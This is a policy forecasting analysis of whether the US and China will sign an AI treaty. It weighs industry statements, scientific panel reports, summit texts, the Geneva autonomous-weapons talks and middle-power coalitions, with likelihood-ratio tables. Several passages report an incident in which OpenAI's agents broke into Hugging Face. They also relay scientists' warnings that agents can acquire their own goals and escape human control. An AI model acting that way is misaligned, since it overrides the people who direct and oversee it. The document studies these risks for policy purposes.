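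AI industry money has gone to election groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups focus mainly on domestic law. Company-funded advertisements urging senators to approve limits shared with China would be much better evidence about the prospects for a treaty.

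### How far ahead companies move

Industry support came 12 months before the Montreal Protocol and 40 months before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Counted from September 2026, the same intervals would put the signing of an AI treaty between September 2027 and January 2030, and the later date would miss the deadline. But governments were already moving towards negotiations when DuPont changed its position, whereas Trump responded to the AI companies by rejecting limits. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority also suggests that company support may not lead to negotiations, since 43 months later no government has begun negotiating one.

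Companies may have more influence over voluntary measures. The White House Accord of 29 September, which came 17 days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, called for outside auditors. The administration could accept that idea without limiting anyone's training, so its quick adoption is weak evidence of whether Washington would accept a cap on training.

The likelihood ratio of 3 for industry support in the historical cases would therefore be far too high for the September statements. Even 1.1 seems generous, and it would raise a 14% forecast only to 15%. Part of that rise would double-count the alarm that helped produce the US–China talks, so the forecast should stay at 14%.

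Other changes in company behaviour would justify more. The table again gives rough estimates for 2027.

| Event in 2027 | Chance if a treaty is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading chief executive calls for pacing | 98% | 96% | 1.02 | 14% | 8% |
| A company delays a frontier training run by six months | 12% | 10% | 1.2 | 16% | 14% |
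| Meta or Nvidia endorses legal limits on training | 10% | 5% | 2 | 25% | 13% |
| Two leading US developers endorse the same written limit for both countries | 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 29% | 11% |
| A leading Chinese developer endorses limits for both countries | 12% | 3% | 4 | 39% | 13% |

Delaying a model's release for a long time would be expensive, but it is weak evidence that an international agreement is more likely, because the company might be delaying only because the model is unsafe. A written limit shared by several companies is better evidence, because they would have to agree on what to measure and accept a number that could hurt them. The limit should count only if its text says it applies even if export controls change, since Beijing has little reason to sign a limit that depends on keeping China behind.

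Anthropic's decision in January will be an early test of its commitment. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security and alignment. If Anthropic extended it while Google and OpenAI kept training, it would lose some of its competitive position, but forecasters would still learn more about Anthropic than about Washington or Beijing.

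## International scientific assessments of AI risk

Several international groups of scientists have assessed AI risk since 2023. Their assessments are harder to dismiss than an AI company's warnings about its own products, which officials may suspect have a commercial motive. The groups' reports could make a treaty more likely if they changed what the US and Chinese governments think they need.

### How experts can change what a government wants

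*Introduction* (Haas, 1992) set out the best-known theory of how this happens. The theory is that when a problem is so technical that officials can't tell what their country's interests are, they turn to an "epistemic community". This is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

When officials are uncertain about a problem, they ask experts for advice. The experts explain how the problem works and what each policy would probably do, and officials use that explanation to work out their country's interests. Over time, some experts gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes standard. One government may also persuade others, so several may want similar policies before they start bargaining.

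A government's interest in a treaty can depend on how it explains an incident such as the Hugging Face attack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers two explanations. The simple one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. A government that believes only the first needs better firewalls, but one that believes the second has a reason to want a treaty, because it needs some control over how companies train models, including companies in a rival country.

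Haas warned that the distribution of power between states still strongly limits what experts can achieve. The expert knowledge he had in mind also excludes guesses about other countries' intentions. Scientists can tell the US government how an AI agent escapes, but they have no special insight into whether China would cheat on an agreement.

The theory also doesn't provide a success rate. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had changed little since 1992 and that most research on it focused narrowly on scientists. Scientific agreement was an issue in six of the nine historical cases. Experts clearly agreed in two of the three successes and two of the three failures, which gives expert agreement a likelihood ratio of 1.

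### Accepting a finding but refusing its cost

A government can believe every word of a scientific report and still decide that acting on it is too expensive. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost a country $50 trillion, and a treaty would halve the chance of one but cost the country $1 trillion in lost growth. The treaty is worthwhile if:

chance of catastrophe × ½ × $50 trillion > $1 trillion

The government therefore wants the treaty only if it thinks the chance is above 4%. If a report raises its estimate from 0.5% to 2%, officials have learned a lot but still don't want the treaty. They would want it if the report raised their estimate from 2% to 6%. A rival that would lose $2 trillion from the same treaty has a break-even point of 8%, so it still wouldn't want the treaty if the report raised its estimate to 6%.

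This is roughly what happened with the Kyoto Protocol. The US Senate resolution against it was mostly about who would bear the cost, and better climate science would not have resolved that objection.

### Who writes the assessments

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs it, writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that more than 70 experts contributed to the 2024 interim version, including 32 nominated by governments and 26 senior advisers. Governments asked them not to recommend policies. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by the UK's science ministry, DSIT, gives the chair ultimate responsibility for the text.

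The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, before the AI summit in Paris. Thirty countries, including the US and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. China also officially backed the February 2026 edition, but the US did not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still lists Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, among its contributors, along with Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, who work in China.

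The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the US and China. They serve three-year terms, independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel publishes annual reports and shorter briefs on non-military AI, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

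Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* reports that the Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the US and Paraguay against. China's vote doesn't commit it to the panel's findings, because the UN neither reviews nor approves them.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings of scientists and policy experts, mostly from China and Western countries. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang convened them, starting in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross.

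In September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and scientists at AI laboratories published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Laboratory scientists can see internal results that outsiders can't, but they don't speak for a government.

These four efforts involve some of the same people. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped to convene the dialogues and co-wrote the September paper. At least three other members of the UN panel also contributed to the 2026 safety report. A forecaster should not count similar warnings from all four as separate pieces of evidence. The UN panel still adds some independent evidence, because none of its American or Chinese members is listed as a contributor to the safety report.

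### Comparing specific claims

Almost every group of experts now calls AI risks serious, so what they wrote about particular dangers is better evidence of whether they agree than a general tone of alarm.

| Danger | Safety report, February 2026 | UN panel, July and September 2026 | Beijing dialogue, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving | Reliable methods for keeping control are lacking | AI must not copy or improve itself without human approval |
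| Biological misuse | Some developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | AI could help private actors spread biological threats | AI must not greatly increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattack | Criminals already use AI, but it may help defenders as much | AI finds serious flaws that attackers and defenders can both use | AI must not carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own |
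| Who endorses the wording | The chair is responsible | Members broadly agree | Every signatory |

The evidence is most specific on cyberattacks. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a standard test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Experts on both sides can check such results, whatever they think about more distant dangers.

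The groups agree that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack, but they disagree on how much. The safety report states that developers could not rule out that a model would help a novice, which is a weaker claim than showing that a novice succeeded with a model's help.

Loss of control is the hardest risk to compare because the groups define it differently. The safety report's definition involves AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack defines it more broadly, as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI stopped its agents, so the attack doesn't meet the safety report's definition, but it arguably met the panel's while it lasted. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether humans have already lost control of an AI system,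 with each citing a respected scientific text.

The brief also contains a causal claim of the kind Haas considered important. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's argument that greater ability reduces ordinary mistakes but can make things worse when a system pursues the wrong goal, because it pursues that goal more effectively. An official who accepts this can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

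A government can't tell from these findings which side of a break-even point such as 4% it is on. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The 2025 safety report found that experts' views on such an outcome within several years ranged from implausible to likely. Because experts disagree this widely, a government that doesn't want limits can easily find a respectable one who agrees with it.

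American and Chinese scientists have signed the same statements, but mainly about what AI should never do. Russell and Yao both signed the Beijing red lines. Two American and two Chinese members of the UN panel affirmed "broad" agreement with its July report, though members were not expected to endorse every point. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The four members probably accept most of the report's claims, but outsiders cannot tell which ones they dispute.

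In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that the American experts whose ideas helped create nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground and shared rivals. AI scientists could have a similar influence without agreeing on the odds of catastrophe, provided they agreed on what governments should limit.

### Where disagreement remains

The hardest disagreements are about remedies, because each remedy hurts either the US or China more. According to the UN panel's July report, 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the US and 15% is in China. A cap on large training runs would therefore probably hurt American companies more.

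The same report finds that developers of open-weight models can do almost nothing to prevent misuse after release. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so restricting them would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models. Washington and Beijing could accept both of the panel's findings, but each could still refuse the remedy that hurts its own companies.

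Many other governments have different priorities. Dwan told Goldberg that Western countries and civil society groups first framed AI at the UN as a human rights issue, while developing countries wanted to discuss it as a tool for growth. These differences affect what a UN report can focus on. The July report covers seven subjects, including schools and farming, and combines security and the environment into one.

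The scientists agree more easily on sharing information about incidents. The September brief notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. If governments act on this finding, that would be weak evidence that they would accept a more demanding one, because acting on it requires little of them and the incident channel is already a step in that direction.

### Do governments use the findings?

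Chinese institutions have been more willing than the US government to use these reports in public. In May 2026 an essay from CICIR, a foreign policy institute in Beijing, cited the International AI Safety Report as evidence that AI is advancing quickly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. CICIR has ties to China's Ministry of State Security, so its choice of source is interesting, but the essay is not official policy. The essay also cites the report for a very general point that Chinese diplomats were already making.

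Chinese state media have also repeated the warnings. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science can't guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Chinese government is evidently comfortable with readers seeing that claim, but this is a much smaller step than adopting it as a reason to limit Chinese developers.

The Trump administration prefers its own assessments, such as the National Security Agency's decisions under Executive Order 14409. The AI passages in the two governments' September texts cite no scientific report.

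The 2026 reports should leave the forecast at 14%, because scientists would have published them whether or not a treaty was coming, and the alarm about the Hugging Face attack already counts towards the SI Dialogue.

### Results that would change the forecast

A danger threshold is a test result that both sides agree to treat as too dangerous, such as a model breaking into seven of ten specified networks without human help. Leading developers already restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but the UN panel notes that the companies set those thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside checks. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders have called for an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, according to Biometric Update, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

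| Event in 2027 | Chance if a treaty is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists from both countries sign a numerical danger threshold | 12% | 10% | 1.2 | 16% | 14% |
| A joint US–China text cites a specific scientific finding | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 20% | 13% |
| Both governments approve a risk assessment line by line | 6% | 3% | 2 | 25% | 14% |
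| Both governments adopt the same danger threshold | 8% | 2% | 4 | 39% | 13% |
| Washington presses American scientists to leave the UN panel | 8% | 12% | 0.67 | 10% | 15% |
| Beijing presses Chinese scientists to leave it | 2% | 5% | 0.4 | 6% | 14% |

These are rough estimates. If several of the positive events happen together, only the largest ratio should count.

Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Delegates argue over each sentence, which can weaken the wording but makes it hard for their governments to disown it later. Line-by-line approval has a likelihood ratio of only 2 because the US stayed out of Kyoto even though governments had approved the 1995 climate finding this way. A shared threshold deserves a higher ratio if the text specifies what a developer must do when a model crosses it. Otherwise, 2 would be enough.

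A US withdrawal would provide relatively little new information, since the United States has already voted against the UN panel and declined to back the 2026 safety report. The panel's two American members also serve in a personal capacity, so the government cannot simply recall them. A Chinese withdrawal would be a worse sign for an agreement because it would reverse China's position.

The next annual report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report*. Its publication is almost certain, so it should not move the forecast. A forecaster should check whether the report gives a probability for loss of control and whether it names the panel members who disagree.

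## Summit agendas and agreements without the US or China

Between June and November 2026, governments held at least eight large meetings that dealt with AI, and none produced a binding rule on how companies develop frontier models. Most of these meetings would have taken place whether or not a US–China treaty was coming, so a forecaster can learn more from the texts they produced than from the fact that they happened.

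### How to read a summit

The verbs in a summit's final declaration are better evidence of what governments have committed to than the summit's title, which the host chooses months in advance and which usually reflects what the host wants leaders to discuss. A government that "recognises" a risk has not promised to act on it, and one that "aims to" reduce the risk can say it tried whatever the result. If a government "will publish" something by March, others can check whether it did. In a treaty, "shall" creates a legal duty. Before a treaty exists, the verb to look for is "negotiate", because it means that governments have agreed to bargain over a text.

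Hosts often get a long list of signatories by removing everything anyone objected to. A useful signpost is whether each summit reports on what the previous one promised, since governments promise more freely when nobody will ask about it later.

| Summit | Title | Most specific promise | Signed by the US and China? | Follow-up on earlier promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Cooperate on frontier risks | Both | First summit |
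| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Propose risk thresholds before Paris | US only | Interim scientific report |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Voluntary projects | China only | No thresholds, some company safety plans |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Voluntary projects | Both | Mainly a new scientific report |
| Geneva, 2027 | To come | To come | To come | To come |

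The focus of the AI summits has clearly shifted. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the New Delhi summit as continuing the move in Paris away from governance and safety, towards innovation and national AI champions. The summits have also grown from about 100 participants at Bletchley to a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, and an event of that size is more like a trade fair than a negotiation.

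The best promise from the AI summits came from Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would count as severe. They planned to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. Anyone who raised a forecast because of Seoul should have lowered it after Paris, nine months later.

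Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits have had limited effect because each host sets its own agenda and the secretariat is improvised. They recommend a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that work on frontier AI can continue while the public event grows. Governments have announced hosts through 2028, but this doesn't make anyone responsible for earlier commitments.

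AI summits have influenced companies and state legislators more than they have influenced the US or Chinese government. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Several did so, and California later made such plans compulsory for large developers. In November, AI100, a research project at Stanford University, concluded that declarations from AI meetings have neither legal force nor any effect on norms, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The claim about norms is too strong, given what followed the Seoul promises.

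The US and China both signed the New Delhi text, but it scores only 2 on the scoring sheet for costly signals, so the forecast should not change. The Geneva summit would be more interesting if the Swiss hosts published a list of past promises and what became of each, or brought back the thresholds.

### The G20's Carolina Principles

In September 2026 the US hosted a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina. All members, including China and Russia, endorsed non-binding principles that the US had proposed (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). The US and China rarely back the same text on technology policy.

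The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists 24 aims, all introduced by "We aim to". The list doesn't mention AI or safety by name. It asks governments to rely on existing law where possible and to consider the drawbacks of delaying new products. The last aim is to promote "voluntary international cooperation", and the preamble calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies.

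The principles say to use existing frameworks "where appropriate" and to limit new rules to gaps in the law. A country could set up a frontier AI agency without contradicting them. News reports made the principles sound stricter than they are. Business Standard wrote that they call on countries to avoid creating new regulators for AI, but the text contains no such request.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six subjects covered in the ministers' longer statement, including intellectual property and technical standards but not safety. The Iranian news agency Mehr contrasts the principles with the G20 leaders' 2023 declaration, which stressed safety and human oversight alongside innovation.

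Some participants wanted more international cooperation. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission cited recent attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also raised the need for international standards and oversight.

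G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles in Miami in mid-December. Adoption is almost certain, so it should not change the forecast. A sentence on reporting AI incidents would be a reason to update, because the US controls the draft as host and would have had to want it included.

### The UN's dialogue and the December meeting

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 as a forum where every member state can discuss AI. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives the number as more than 170.

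*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) quotes the UN's description of the Dialogue as a space for governments and others "to deliberate". The Dialogue is not a negotiation, and it produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, that no government had to sign.

During the preparations, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Advanced chips and computing are concentrated in the US and China (Chatham House, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, 2026), so most governments have more reason to worry about being left behind. A UN text that reflects its members' priorities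 may therefore include little about limits on frontier models.

The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Experts at a forum that Tanner and colleagues organised in July doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance without US–China cooperation on specific problems. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate other institutions. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

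On 15 December the General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI, which Biometric Update describes as a way to build political support for the May session. Diplomats don't normally adopt resolutions at informal meetings, so the most useful signpost is how the American and Chinese delegates respond to Singapore's proposal for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards.

Singapore's foreign minister made that proposal in September, citing the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the US couldn't stop such talks from starting, but the Assembly couldn't require the US to join any resulting agreement.

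Deadlines set by outsiders are not evidence that governments will reach an agreement. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked for an international agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). With a few weeks left, no government is negotiating such an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the same deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and governments missed that deadline too.

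### Autonomous weapons: who wanted binding rules

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that UN discussions of these weapons grew out of a 2013 report by a human rights investigator. Since 2014 governments have held the discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

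A protocol on autonomous weapons would fall outside the working definition because it would not cover development. But autonomous weapons are the only AI subject on which most of the world has spent a decade trying to write a treaty, and those attempts show how military powers react to proposed legal limits.

The previous review conference, in December 2021, failed to adopt binding controls (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). The outlook seemed better in autumn 2026. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible accord without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The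 Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China was one of nine states that abstained.

Support shrank as the demands became more specific. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly. Fifty asked for a strict mandate to negotiate them, and the Irish-led group among them proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026)). Only seven put forward the proposal to launch negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. A forecaster who had seen only the October vote would have overestimated how hard most governments would push for such rules.

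The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. This was consistent with its wider policy, since the 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

### Five days in Geneva

The review conference opened on 16 November and stalled the same morning because Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, join the debate. The objection stopped the conference from adopting an agenda, and delegates spent much of the week in closed informal talks.

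A draft text that AFP saw late in the week would have launched negotiations on a framework protocol that would mostly restate how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. One diplomat said only one delegation was actively opposing a process built around negotiations (HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, disagreed that Russia was alone, saying "nobody's innocent" and suggesting that other countries were behind it.

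UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Under the agreed text, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Experts now have two years to work on the instrument and may recommend whether it should be binding, which governments will decide in 2028.

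Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had only agreed to talk for a 14th year (Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Both descriptions fit the text. If the experts recommend a protocol in 2028 and all governments agree, it could take effect around mid-2029 at the earliest, because it enters into force six months after 20 states accept it.

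### What a consensus rule hides

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block one. Suppose each party had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a draft. The chance that nobody objects would be:

0.99^128 ≈ 28%

With only two parties, it would be 98%. A failure in Geneva is therefore weak evidence about a US-China agreement, because it mainly reflects the view of the most reluctant country participating.

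The rule also lets other countries avoid revealing their positions. If Russia is certain to block a mandate, a government that dislikes the mandate can stay quiet or even support it. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that, according to diplomats quoted by the Guardian, the American delegates, unlike the Russians, looked for a route to consensus. But the US never had to show whether it would have blocked a binding mandate alone.

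China's position is equally unclear. It abstained in October, then expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one, in November. China risked nothing by this change while Russia was blocking the talks. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's stance a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Even the positions of friendly governments are uncertain. The Guardian listed France and Germany among the 50 states asking for a strict mandate on 6 November, and among the opponents of a binding law two weeks later. A statement from Germany's foreign ministry partly explains the discrepancy. The ministry was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out other mandates that could win consensus (HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*).

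Suppose Geneva had a 90% chance of failing to produce a mandate for a binding treaty if a US–China agreement on AI is coming, and a 95% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 90/95, or about 0.95, which lowers a 14% forecast to 13.4%. This change is too small to record, so the forecast stays at 14%.

The next signpost is whether most states give up on consensus. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes a search for alternatives through regional groups and the UN General Assembly. In 2008, governments that had gone outside the CCW's consensus process agreed a treaty against cluster munitions, which the US, China and Russia never joined.

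### The Council of Europe's convention

The most developed binding text on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The first ten signatories included the EU, the UK and the United States, then under President Biden. Canada and Japan signed in 2025.

A member of the convention must ensure that AI systems used by its public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must require risk assessments, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and provide a remedy if a system violates their rights. A member has more freedom with private companies, and can either apply the convention's duties to them directly or address the same risks in some other way. Each member must also consider whether to suspend or ban uses of AI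 that it thinks are incompatible with human rights, and report to the other members on what it has done.

The exemptions remove most of what a treaty on frontier AI would cover. Members don't have to apply the convention to national security activities, and it doesn't cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they broke into Hugging Face. The convention might still cover them under the exception for testing, but only if the break-in interfered with someone's rights.

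The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025. A forecaster could learn little about the US or China from its entry into force, because a few small European countries could provide most of the ratifications.

China did not help write the convention. Once it is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other countries to join, but only if every existing member agrees. A single member could keep China out, so the convention is a poor candidate for a treaty that binds both the US and China.

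### Voluntary groups on each side

| Initiative | Organiser | Legally binding? | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Council of Europe | Yes, for states that ratify | Signed, not ratified | Outside |
| Hiroshima AI Process | G7 | No | Member | Outside |
| Pax Silica | US | No | Founder | Outside |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Founding agreement, no clear commitments | Outside | Founder |
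| Call for Control | Finland and Norway | No | Outside | Outside |

The G7 created the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. It includes a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI and, since February 2025, a form for reporting what they have done. Officials updated the form in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian, France, a month later didn't refer to the process, Tanner and colleagues note. Ministries can keep such a scheme going for years after leaders lose interest.

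The reporting work could still be useful to the US and China. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues discussed efforts to spread an incident taxonomy from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The US and China still need a definition of "incident" for their channel, and adopting an existing one would be quicker than writing their own.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese government presents it as a way to help other countries build their own AI. Speakers at the experts' forum noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and described it as more about optics than clear commitments.

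Pax Silica, the American counterpart to China's project, is about supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026, its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including the EU. Several participants in the forum worried that the American and Chinese projects would together further divide AI governance into two camps. Neither country's project limits what its own companies may build.

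The US and China both declined to sign this year's international declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The Dutch defence minister called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each country would gain if all showed restraint but fears being the only one to do so.

### What a coalition of middle powers could do

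Countries without frontier laboratories, often called middle powers, have begun to organise. Alanoca and Okolo trace the attention that middle-power cooperation received in New Delhi to a speech by Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney in January 2026. The Call for Control, which 22 leaders signed in September, set out a more specific programme.

Their strongest tool is access to their markets. Suppose an American developer earns $60 billion a year, a quarter of it in coalition countries, and keeps 30% of its revenue as profit. Leaving those markets would cost it:

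$60 billion × 25% × 30% = $4.5 billion a year

The company would comply if the coalition demanded independent tests that cost $500 million a year, but it would leave the coalition's market over a training limit that cost $20 billion. A coalition could therefore spread testing and incident reporting, but probably not a cap on frontier training. The EU's AI Act already applies a mild version of this approach by placing duties on the developers of the most powerful models sold in Europe, wherever those developers are based.

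The coalition has less power over Chinese open-weight models, because it can't control who downloads them. Washington could also put pressure on the coalition by threatening to withdraw access to American models or impose tariffs. Tanner and colleagues report that after Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June, many members of Pax Silica sought reassurance that they would keep their access. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

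### A text to join later, or a sign of rival blocs?

Supporters of these agreements hope that smaller countries will write the text, build the institutions and gain experience, and that the great powers will join once conditions improve. The opposing view is that such agreements exist because the great powers are absent, and that each side then builds its own group and has less reason to join the other's.

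The bans on landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) support the pessimists. Most countries wrote these treaties over the objections of major military powers, and neither the US nor China has joined any of them. Several countries near Russia have left the landmine ban since the invasion of Ukraine.

The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime influenced a wider UN treaty, but 24 years after the convention opened, the US and China had still not joined the same agreement. The convention opened in 2001, and the US ratified it in 2006. American officials had helped write it and it matched US law, so joining required few legal changes. China stayed out, while Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, with procedures for collecting electronic evidence that closely resemble the European ones. China signed the UN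 treaty when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the US did not.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the best example of an agreement that drew in outsiders. It had a fund for developing countries, and it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them another reason to join. The three weapons bans offered major military powers no comparable reward. An AI agreement is more likely to attract such a power if joining brings customers, chips or data that it couldn't get otherwise.

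Several events would help to show which view fits AI. The estimates below are for 2027.

| Event in 2027 | Chance if a treaty is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers sign the Geneva summit's declaration | 66% | 60% | 1.1 | 15% | 12% |
| The General Assembly opens talks on an AI convention | 12% | 10% | 1.2 | 16% | 14% |
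| The US and China both vote to open them | 5% | 1% | 5 | 45% | 14% |
| A coalition makes independent tests a condition of market access | 12% | 8% | 1.5 | 20% | 13% |
| A US–China text adopts a definition or standard from another forum | 18% | 9% | 2 | 25% | 13% |
| Either power asks to join an AI agreement it didn't help to write | 4% | 2% | 2 | 25% | 14% |
| A US- or Chinese-led group bars members from joining the other side's | 2% | 4% | 0.5 | 8% | 14% |

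These updates overlap, as in the earlier tables.

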